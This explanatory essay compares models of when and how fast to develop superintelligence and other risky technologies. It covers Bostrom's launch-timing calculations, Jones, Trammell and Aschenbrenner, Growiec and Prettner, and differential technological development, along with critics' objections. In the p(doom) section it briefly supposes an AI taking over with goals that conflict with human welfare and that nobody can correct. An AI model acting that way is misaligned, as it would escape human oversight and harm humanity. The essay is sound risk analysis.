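Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks the comparison opponents often make, to Russian roulette, is misleading because anyone who declines to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. Without surgery, the heart patient has perhaps a few months to live, with a small chance of a fatal attack each day. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but if it works it brings many years of better health. A patient who expects a more skilful surgeon to become available may have reason to wait, though not indefinitely.

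Bostrom's first calculation compares launching now with never launching. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when x is below about 97%. This is the formula from the last section with g set to zero.

The much-discussed 97% figure shows less than it seems to, because it compares launching only with never launching, which is a weak alternative. At a risk of 90%, launching now gives people a life expectancy of 140 years, compared with 40 if no launch ever happens. But if research lowers the risk by 10% a year, waiting 15 years before launching gives them about 780 years.

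The threshold also depends on how much a successful launch would extend life. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also assumes that everybody gets the longer life, but one reader objected that the rich might keep the new medicine for themselves. If only a tenth of people received it and the rest lived as they do now, his threshold would fall to 77%.

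### How long to wait

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best waiting time for many combinations of starting risk and safety progress. These are some of the results when every year of life counts equally:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
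| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

At a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is longest when research lowers the risk at a moderate rate. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to stop waiting, and very slow research isn't worth waiting for because too many people die in the meantime. If research lowers a 50% risk by only 1% a year, the best choice for people alive today is to accept the risk immediately.

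Bostrom tests how far this depends on valuing all years of life equally, since some people care less about years in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years of life now, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, rather than 35 times as much, and the go/no-go threshold falls from 97% to 44%. The best waiting time changes much less. With a 50% starting risk and 10% progress, it rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

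If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life today, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Improving life after the launch beyond that has a limited effect, because waiting makes people more likely to survive to enjoy it. Even if the future would be infinitely good, an immediate launch is never optimal in the model when the risk is above 34% and research is cutting it by 10% a year.

Bostrom also allows for risk aversion. Few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die, which suggests that they value the extra years less than the ones they already have. He borrows a curve from health economics in which the value of x years of life is proportional to x^0.74. This lengthens the wait from 6.7 years to 8.4, with a risk at launch of 21%. The curve implies rather mild risk aversion, though. Leaving discounting aside, someone with 40 years left who followed it would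 accept a coin flip between immediate death and 103 more years, which many people would surely refuse.

The averages also hide a conflict between the old and the young. In the version without discounting, a person with ten years left should want a launch within a month, at a risk of nearly 50%, while a person with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 14%. The sick and the poor generally have less to lose as well, so Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

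Bostrom also considers a view that favors a later launch, on which a life is roughly complete at about 70 and further years add little. An early launch would then risk a serious loss for the young and offer the old almost nothing. He rejects this view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

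### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studies a related problem in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year people use it, and a planner chooses how long to run it. This is a state risk, whereas Bostrom and Binder model a step risk. According to Bostrom, Jones finds that the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

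For example, suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people can switch it off and keep what they have gained. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as they value a year of life at less than ten times a year's consumption. If they currently value it at six times, they should keep using AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and a year of life becomes worth more by comparison. They should stop when it is worth ten times a year's consumption.

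How soon this happens depends on the curvature of utility. If the value of an extra dollar halves when consumption doubles (logarithmic utility), they should run the AI for 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction reaches 33%. If the value falls to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. If it falls to an eighth, they should stop after about two and a half years, at a risk of just over 2%. Economists find this curvature hard to measure, yet a modest change in it greatly changes how much extinction risk they should accept.

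Jones also finds that people should tolerate far more cumulative risk if AI lowers mortality too, because extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer in the way that extra consumption does. If AI doubled everyone's life expectancy and did nothing for incomes, people alive today would still gain expected years of life even with a one-off extinction risk of just under 50%. In Bostrom's results, too, most of the case for an early launch comes from the hope of longer lives, so someone who expects AI to bring wealth but no cure for ageing should be much more cautious.

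### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

The argument so far has assumed that safety research progresses at a constant pace. Bostrom thinks it would go fastest just after developers have built an AGI and before they deploy it widely. Until then, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess what an AGI will be like. Once it exists, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. After a while they run out of easy problems, and progress slows again.

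In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and research lowers the risk by 10% a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 10% for the following five years, and 2% from then on. If launching today would carry a 50% risk, the risk is 30% when AGI arrives. The best pause at that point is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to 15%.

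Bostrom also considers a planner who can shorten the time before AGI. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, safety progress until then is 5% a year and the starting risk is again 50%. The planner should skip the ten years entirely, build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, at a risk of 26%. Taking the full ten years and then pausing for the same time would lower the risk to 16%, but too many people would die during the wait. This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means approaching AGI quickly and then slowing down for the last and most dangerous stage.

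The pause lengths deserve some suspicion because most of those in his table (3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years) are exactly the points at which he assumes that progress slows down. The advice to pause for about a year therefore largely restates his assumption that fast progress will last about a year. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research advances when researchers have an AGI to study. If the burst of progress never came, the case for hurrying towards AGI would rest only on the daily deaths.

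The best pause also depends on the death rate. In a scenario where AGI already exists and carries an 80% risk, the best pause is 6.3 years. It would be 18 years if medicine first cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and 2.6 years if AI-enabled weapons or wars doubled the death rate.

One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is without superintelligence, even though a breakthrough would greatly change his conclusions. Bostrom answered that progress against ageing has been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes that possibility as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible.

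### Launching on evidence

All these calculations assume that people know how dangerous a launch would be, but in Bostrom's last model they don't. When AGI arrives, the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Research lowers the risk in phases as before, and developers run a safety test each time it has fallen by another fifth. The probability that a system fails a test equals its current risk.

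After each test the developers revise their risk estimate by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to the possibilities that made the result more likely. They begin with an average risk of 50%, and research has brought it down to 40% by the time of the first test. A pass lowers their estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The tests are crude, so they can distinguish a terrible system from a fairly safe one but can hardly tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

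The solution is now a policy rather than a date. It specifies whether to launch or keep working at each moment, given the record of passes and failures so far. When AGI is available from the start and later progress is slow, the best policy leads to a launch after 1.4 years on average if the system's initial risk was 1%. If the initial risk was 99%, the average is 8.9 years, by which time the system's risk is still about 38%.

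Testing can delay or hasten a launch. Compared with the best fixed date, it postpones the average launch by 1.5 years in one scenario and lowers the risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years but raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. The benefit is small in all eight scenarios, at most 3.6% of expected utility, because the tests are infrequent and weak. On the other hand, Bostrom gives each test an independent chance of catching a dangerous system. Real tests may miss the same dangers, in which case a run of passes would be much weaker evidence of safety.

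A commenter worried that a civilization following such models would never launch. If the best choice this year is to wait three more years, the best choice next year might also be to wait three more, since a new generation will have an equally long life ahead of it. This doesn't happen in Bostrom's basic model, because the rule is to launch once the risk falls below a fixed level, and the risk keeps falling.

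But Bostrom sees a practical version of the problem. Decision makers could find a reason to postpone every launch date, just as people who resolve to swim often balk at the edge of cold water. The people in charge may also always be healthy and middle-aged, and so gain from waiting. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay unless a single project or international body controlled the timing. The policy is also useless if the people in charge would go ahead after a failed test.

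### Would anyone accept the gamble?

Many readers disliked Bostrom's paper when he posted it on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. One pointed to a footnote that defines the risk more generally as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. Under that definition, the go/no-go calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. The reader added that the 97% chance of extinction is even worse for anyone who cares at all about the future, because the 3% who survive the certain killing could rebuild.

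Bostrom replied that he had not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy rises if the risk is below that level, and his later models include some of what it omits. He also argued that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would give the survivors and the dead very unequal lives.

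The reader answered that the objection also applies to the later models, at whatever risk remains when launching becomes optimal. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the remaining risk is 32%. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing gives a reason to reject the lottery, but it does little to make a 32% chance of losing everyone attractive.

The mathematician Olle Häggström objects instead, in *Full speed ahead!*, that Bostrom puts a calculation of well-being in place of what people actually want. He suggests that ordinary people would not accept a 95%, 20%, or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

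Häggström offers no survey to support his guess about ordinary people, and those who are dying might answer differently. But consent is a serious gap in the surgery analogy, because a patient who consents to an operation risks only their own life. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point, and Bostrom replied that one can study how a choice affects people's interests without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the research, but it also means that a laboratory can't use the numbers to justify going ahead on everyone else's behalf. Bostrom agrees that the numbers alone don't support any particular policy.

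### Leaving out future people

The most common objection on LessWrong was to the person-affecting view itself. One commenter pointed out that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked humanity's survival for any slim chance of living forever, and people alive today might never have been born. Häggström suspects that Bostrom has given himself an excuse, because when critics call his conclusions reckless, he can say the conclusions follow from a view he was merely exploring.

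Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the view as a complete guide to what should happen, but thinks it deserves some weight alongside others. He considers studying one view at a time a reasonable way to approach a complicated question. He had planned to repeat the analysis from an impersonal perspective, but set it aside and says he may never finish it. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live. His critic agreed that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

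Another commenter calculated how much longer people could wait if they cared even a little about future generations. The calculation assumes that the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. People who care only about themselves should launch after eight months, when the risk is about 19%, and can expect to live 1,120 years. If they will give up a tenth of that expected lifespan for future generations, they can wait 11 years, which lowers the risk at launch to about 6% and still lets them expect to live 1,008 years.

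The same sacrifice adds at least four years to every waiting time in Bostrom's basic table, so the table no longer includes any immediate launches. Life expectancy changes slowly near its peak, while the risk at launch keeps falling by a tenth every year, so people alive today can make extinction much less likely by giving up a fairly small part of their own life expectancy.

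## The case for moving faster through the dangerous stage

The calculations about when to launch a superintelligence put most of the danger in a single event. Other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could arrive in any year. If a civilization has to live through a period with such dangers, slowing down makes the period longer. The third position is that the civilization should move quickly to whatever will make it safe.

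Trammell and Aschenbrenner worked out the mathematics of this position, arguing that people who care about the survival of civilization should usually want technology as a whole to advance faster, even if that makes the next few decades more dangerous.

### Counting risk by level of technology

Let A be the overall level of technology, and assume that the hazard rate depends on nothing else. Call the hazard rate at each level δ(A), and the speed at which the civilization passes through that level v(A). Crossing a small interval dA takes dA/v(A) years and adds δ(A) × dA/v(A) to the cumulative hazard. Over all levels, the total is

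H = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA.

This is the usual cumulative hazard, added up over levels of technology instead of years. The civilization has to cross every level whatever its speed, and speed appears only in the denominator, so going faster through any range of levels lowers H, as long as H is finite to begin with.

For example, a world might spend 20 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and the next 20 at 1% a year, and then be safe. Its cumulative hazard is 0.22, which gives a 20% chance of ruin. At double speed, each stage lasts ten years and the chance of ruin falls to 10%. But the dangerous stage now begins in year 10 instead of year 20, so the chance of ruin over the first 20 years rises from 2% to 10%. People living then would have good reason to think faster progress had made their world more dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this the "illusion of risky growth" in their slides. Someone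 who cares only about the near future might sensibly want to slow down, while someone who cares about the distant future should want to speed up.

If technology stops advancing while any yearly risk of ruin remains, ruin is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than it is now, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of modern biotechnology again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

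"Eventually" can be a very long time, though. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilization that stood still would have an even chance of lasting almost 700 years, and a ten-year pause would lower its chance of survival by about one percentage point. The result is a strong argument against stopping forever but a weak one against a short pause.

If the hazard never falls fast enough for its total over time to be finite, ruin is certain. A temporary burst of speed can't prevent it, but a permanent acceleration might. Suppose the hazard is 1% divided by the level of technology. Ruin is certain if technology rises by one level a year, but if technology grows with the square of time, the hazard falls fast enough to give the civilization about a 98% chance of surviving forever.

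### When protection runs on its own clock

The derivation assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. (Speeding up only the protective ones would be better still, but that changes the order of inventions as well as the pace.) Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective policies and tools improve on their own schedule. The hazard is the level of technology, which grows as (1 + t)^k in year t, multiplied by a safety factor that shrinks as 1/(1 + t)². The hazard is therefore proportional to (1 + t)^(k − 2), and its total over all time is finite only if k is below 1.

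With an initial hazard of 5% a year and k = 0.5, the cumulative hazard over all time is 0.1, and the civilization has a 90% chance of surviving forever. If technology speeds up to k = 1.5 and protection stays the same, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that the chance of ruin is 60% after a century and 95% after a thousand years, and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy imagines a practical case of this kind. A philanthropist pays for reforms that make scientific institutions more productive, and the reforms bring forward a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons. AI might be on its way to providing a defence, but because it advances mostly outside those institutions, the reforms do not speed up that defence.

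One reader of Aschenbrenner's work objected in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* that the case for speed probably fails if the risk is low today and very high at some later peak, as it might be with AI. In the simple model, a high peak strengthens the case for speed, because the civilization has to cross it anyway. The objection is stronger if time spent before the peak can lower it. Suppose the hazard is 0.01% a year now, and a later stage will last ten years at 5% a year, adding 0.5 to the cumulative hazard. Waiting 20 years before entering that stage adds only 0.002. If safety research in those years halves the later hazard, it removes 0.25. But spending 20 extra years inside the stage would add 1.0 if nothing else changed. On these numbers, the civilization should delay the dangerous stage to do safety research, then move through it quickly.

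### Why a richer society might become safer

The simple model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, hurrying towards a safer future could rest on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope". They look to economics for a reason why the hazard might fall.

In their second model, A is the most a society could consume, and it actually consumes a share x. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by monitoring for new diseases or banning a dangerous but profitable process. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

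δ = d × A^α × x^β,

where d sets the overall scale of the danger. Better technology raises the hazard if x stays the same, and greater sacrifice lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so a society can always reduce the hazard by keeping its consumption constant and spending all further gains on safety. With α = 1 and β = 2, for instance, the hazard is dC²/A, and doubling A at constant consumption halves it.

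A planner chooses x over time, weighing consumption against the chance of losing the future. At first people are poor, an extra dollar is worth a lot to them, and x = 1. The hazard rises along with technology. Once they are rich enough, they start giving up consumption, and they do so until the benefit of consuming 1% more just equals the expected harm from the extra hazard. This condition is

C^(1 − γ) = β × δ × V,

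where V is the value of the civilization's future and γ measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Doubling consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ. If γ is above 1, even limitless consumption has a finite value, so V approaches a ceiling. The hazard must then fall as consumption grows. At γ = 1.5, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard.

The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the idea in environmental economics that pollution grows as poor countries industrialize and shrinks once they can afford to clean up. Whether the hazard falls fast enough for survival to be possible depends on γ. If γ is 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for the total hazard to be finite. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a positive level. Survival is possible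 only if γ is above 1, and many economists' estimates suggest that it is.

They simulate a world that starts in 1949, with γ = 1.5 and growth of 2% a year. They set the hazard at about 0.1% a year today, and it begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that by only 0.7 percentage points, because the jump removes ten years at a yearly hazard of slightly more than 0.1%. The gain would be larger if the hazard were higher.

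Faster growth also helps indirectly in the model, because a planner who expects a richer future has more to lose and gives up more for safety now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since speed helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

In the simulation, the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard reaches its peak, which implies that the ideal amount to spend today is zero. The paper acknowledges that this is awkward and explains that a different formula for the first few dollars of safety spending removes the problem without changing the long-run result.

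Some evidence suggests that people do buy more safety as they get richer. Clancy notes that health has taken a growing share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with major health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970. But this evidence is correlational, and most of it concerns visible dangers that affect people personally. A society might spend heavily on cancer treatment and still neglect an unfamiliar risk of extinction.

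### Does the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it is powerful enough to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. The case for hurrying through this period depends heavily on how safe the world becomes afterwards. With a 20% chance of extinction per century, a civilization would last about four more centuries on average. If the risk fell to 1%, it would last 99 centuries on average, and at 0.1%, nearly a thousand.

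The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such a fall in risk is coming. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that people who believe the present risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain how humanity will learn to manage this technology.

One common answer is that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds this too vague. He considers a world whose nations are so united that they act for humanity as a whole. For a government that now represents 5% of the world's people, caring about everyone would make preventing extinction 20 times as important. For India or China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor. His comparison leaves out that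 unity could also end arms races, but it does show how greatly wisdom would have to reduce the risk.

Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve among the best arguments for a passing time of perils. He makes three objections to the version that Aschenbrenner published in 2020:

- It treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who fear extinction worry about technologies such as AI and synthetic biology.
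- Safety technology can be dangerous too. A system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.
- The result assumes that society spends the ideal amount on safety. But every country would prefer others to pay, and elections reward quick results.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their current model is robust to Thorstad's criticism. That seems right for the first objection, because the hazard now depends directly on technology, but it is less convincing for the second. If safety measures create enough new danger, β may not be larger than α, and society in the model can then avoid catastrophe only by letting consumption fall to zero. Aschenbrenner had already warned in a 2019 draft that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon yields less and less.

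They accept much of the third objection. If policy is poor, speeding up may help less or even do harm, although they think the failure would have to be severe and lasting to outweigh the benefits of growth. In the 2019 online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman described a failure that wealth might not fix, in which countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered and may go on doing so however rich they become.

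### When the danger comes from experiments

The results so far apply when the danger comes from technology a civilization already has. The results are different for step risk, which comes from trying something new, such as an experiment with an unfamiliar virus or the first run of a more capable AI system.

Charles Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model of invention assumes that each invention carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving a hundred inventions is therefore the same whether they take ten years or a thousand, so society can reduce the risk by stopping early but not by slowing down. When γ is above 1, Jones's planner eventually stops inventing, because people are so well off that further riches aren't worth the risk.

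More generally, let the step hazard per year be proportional to v^ζ, where v is speed. Crossing a given range of technology takes time proportional to 1/v, so the total step hazard is proportional to v^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, as in Jones's model, speed doesn't affect the total. Going faster lowers the total if ζ is below 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1, which might happen if rushed experiments get less checking.

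Most real situations probably combine state risk with step risk. Let v = 1 be today's speed, and let S be the state hazard of crossing a dangerous stage at that speed. If ζ is 2, the step hazard of the crossing is kv for some constant k, and the total is

H = S/v + kv.

This is smallest when S/v² = k, or v = √(S/k). With S = 0.5 and k = 0.2, the best speed is about 1.6 times today's:

| Speed | State hazard | Step hazard | Total | Chance of ruin |
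|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 54% |

With S = 0.1 and k = 0.4, however, the best speed is half of today's. A fixed risk for each invention, as in Jones's model, would raise H equally at every speed, so it would not change the best speed. Even at the best speed in the table, the chance of ruin is 47%, so finding the right pace does much less good than making the technology and the experiments safer.

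In the abstract of their December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate "is typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. This is more careful than saying that faster is safer, because today's growth could already be above that rate. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, drew a bolder lesson from the paper: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That is true only when growth is below the risk-minimizing rate, because above it slowing down lowers the risk.

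The strongest reason to doubt the case for speed is that most of today's risk may come from new experiments. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* used Bostrom's urn to ask whether faster growth just means drawing the same balls sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that it does if each draw carries a fixed risk. But then slowing down achieves nothing either, unless civilization eventually stops drawing or uses the time to make the remaining draws safer.

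They also argue that good policy can favour speed even when rushing is dangerous. In one version of their model, β is 2, γ is 1.5, and doubling the speed would quadruple the step hazard per year if the planner did not respond by giving up more consumption for safety. Once such sacrifices are under way, briefly doubling the speed lowers the cumulative hazard of crossing a given range of technology by about a third.

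This result depends on protection that covers many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works equally well for one laboratory or ten, so it costs less per experiment when many experiments run at the same time. Protective equipment doesn't bring this saving, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the savings from shared protection are smaller than their formula implies. Safety tests on AI systems seem more like protective equipment, since developers have to test each new system separately.

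### Is the risk worth taking?

The fastest safe pace may still carry some risk, and people might accept more risk for the benefits of science. Clancy estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. He also estimates that, leaving aside the end of civilization, engineered pandemics would have to kill roughly 0.15% of the population each year, or about 12 million people today, to cancel the benefits of faster science.

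Clancy takes his estimates of the actual risk from a tournament in which about 170 people debated and forecast threats to humanity. Half were experts in the relevant fields, and half were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts' median estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100 was 10%, and the superforecasters' was 4%. Clancy finds that both groups' forecasts imply extra deaths well below his threshold, which supports faster science.

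Adding the possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. One version of Clancy's model favours not speeding up science if the experts are right and the future is worth more than a century of present-day welfare. With the superforecasters' estimate, only someone who placed an enormous value on the distant future would object to speeding it up. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, although nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

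His report doesn't cover the risks of AI itself. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates how much AI risk a planner should accept for economic growth. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity.) It compares a world that grows by 1.75% a year under human control with one in which AI makes the important decisions and the economy grows by as much as 30% a year.

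They split p(doom) into four steps: the chance that such an AI arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with human welfare, and, if they don't at first, that they later go wrong and nobody can correct them. If each chance is 50%, p(doom) is about 19%. Other combinations also give about 20% but can imply very different futures. For example, the AI may never arrive in one future, and may take over but turn out well in another.

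With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the immediate extinction risk the planner should accept depends almost entirely on γ. When γ is 1, the highest acceptable risk is 45%. At 1.5, which the paper treats as realistic, it is 0.28%, and at 2 it is about 0.001%. When γ is above 1, people today are already close to the maximum well-being that consumption can give them, so even very fast growth adds little. If extinction were certain to follow AI eventually, a planner with γ = 1.5 would accept AI only if extinction were at least 196 years away.

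These figures include the benefits of higher consumption but not of longer lives, which Jones found can justify much more risk. They are also based on the assumption that the gamble doesn't change the other dangers humanity faces, though Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that AI might reduce those dangers by designing vaccines or enforcing disarmament.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, however, wealth leads to safety only if γ is above 1, and in that case the extra consumption is worth very little compared with survival. A faster pace is therefore justified only if it lowers the risk of ruin.

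Whether developing AI faster reduces the total risk of ruin depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. Growiec and Prettner think humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years on average if natural disasters were the only threat, and that nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps a factor of ten to a hundred. If the background risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, a decade without advanced AI carries about a 0.1% chance of ruin. At Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% a year, the chance is about 1%. Delaying AI by a decade would therefore make ruin less likely if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than the background risk over that decade.

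## The case for changing the order: protective technologies first

The fourth position is that a civilization should change the order in which it develops technologies, so that the means of containing a dangerous technology exist before it arrives. Speeding up or slowing down all technology doesn't change the order, because it moves vaccines and engineered viruses by the same amount.

People who want to halt AI research and people who want to hurry through the dangerous stage can both agree with developing protective technologies first. The harder questions are whether people can recognize these technologies in advance and develop them without also developing the dangerous ones.

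### If everything gets invented anyway

In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which aims to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. *Differential technological development*, an introduction on the EA Forum, collects his statements of the idea. His 2019 version replaces "implementation" with "development". The change matters because many people may know how to build a weapon even if nobody has built it.

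An obvious objection is that somebody will eventually invent whatever can be invented. A careful version of this is Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Anders Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that this can't be true of every machine, since there are too many possible designs to build them all. It is more plausible for capabilities. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

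Bostrom replies that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Sandberg sees no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. If rockets had come well before nuclear weapons, some people might already have been living off Earth when nuclear war became possible.

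Bostrom also notices that scientists use the futility argument selectively. When a government proposes to cut a field's funding, they often protest that researchers elsewhere will make the same discoveries anyway, but they almost never say this about a proposed increase.

### Three ways to make a technology safer

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turn Bostrom's idea into advice for funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, in which governments pushed low-emission energy forward so that it could replace fossil fuels. They recommend looking at technologies as a group and asking which ones reduce the risks from others. They describe three kinds of risk-reducing technology:

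- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s to prevent unauthorized use.
- Defensive technologies leave it unchanged but reduce the harm it does, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- Substitute technologies offer the same benefits with less risk, so that fewer people want the dangerous version. Solar power is the standard example.

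Each kind of protective technology lowers a different factor in the hazard rate. Suppose 100 laboratories work with dangerous viruses, each has a 0.1% chance of an accident every month, and one accident in ten would end civilization. The hazard is 100 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 1% a month. A substitute reduces the number of laboratories, a safety technology makes accidents rarer, and a defence makes an accident less likely to end civilization. The three factors multiply, so halving each cuts the hazard to an eighth.

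Safety technologies also tend to work badly when they arrive late. Sandberg reports that military units resented the locks on nuclear weapons, were slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to all zeros.

Sandbrink and colleagues offer their approach as one way to generate policies, which governments would then have to judge on wider grounds. The approach requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to affect how soon it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in use when he wrote, so Google, the US National Security Agency and others set out to deploy resistant methods before anyone could build such a computer.

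### Two inventions in either order

This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of order. Over the next 60 months, a civilization will develop a risky technology, R, and a protective one, P. R adds a hazard of 1% a month, or 0.2% once P exists. The civilization can have one now and the other in 24 months.

| | Months 1–24 | Months 25–60 | Cumulative hazard | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
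| R first | 24 × 1% = 0.24 | 36 × 0.2% = 0.072 | 0.312 | 27% |
| P first | 0 | 36 × 0.2% = 0.072 | 0.072 | 7% |

The last 36 months are the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the first 24, when the civilization has only one of the two technologies.

This example is biased against R because it has so far given R no benefits. Suppose R also removes a background hazard of b a month, as an advanced AI might do by preventing pandemics. If P comes first, the civilization faces that hazard for 24 months, and its cumulative hazard is 24b + 0.072. R should therefore come first only if 24b is greater than 0.24, which means b is above 1% a month. At 0.5% a month, putting P first gives a 17% chance of ruin, well below the 27% for putting R first. At 1.5%, putting P first gives a 35% chance, so R should come first.

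P may have dangers of its own. If it adds a hazard of x a month, it should still come first as long as b + x is below 1%. A funder therefore has to show only that the world would be safer during the gap with P alone than with R alone, not that P is harmless.

This condition does not depend on the length of the gap, but the length matters if R's danger is a step risk. Suppose launching R carries a one-time 20% chance of ruin without P and 4% with it, and that a successful launch permanently ends the background hazard. Waiting 24 months for P is worthwhile if the background hazard is below about 0.76% a month. If P takes ten years, the hazard has to be below about 0.15% a month.

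### Should AI come before biotechnology?

In 2002 Bostrom argued that superintelligence should come early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point whatever the order, and that a superintelligence could help defend against nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), the physicist Michael Nielsen replies that superintelligence makes the situation worse if it helps attackers more than defenders. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective.

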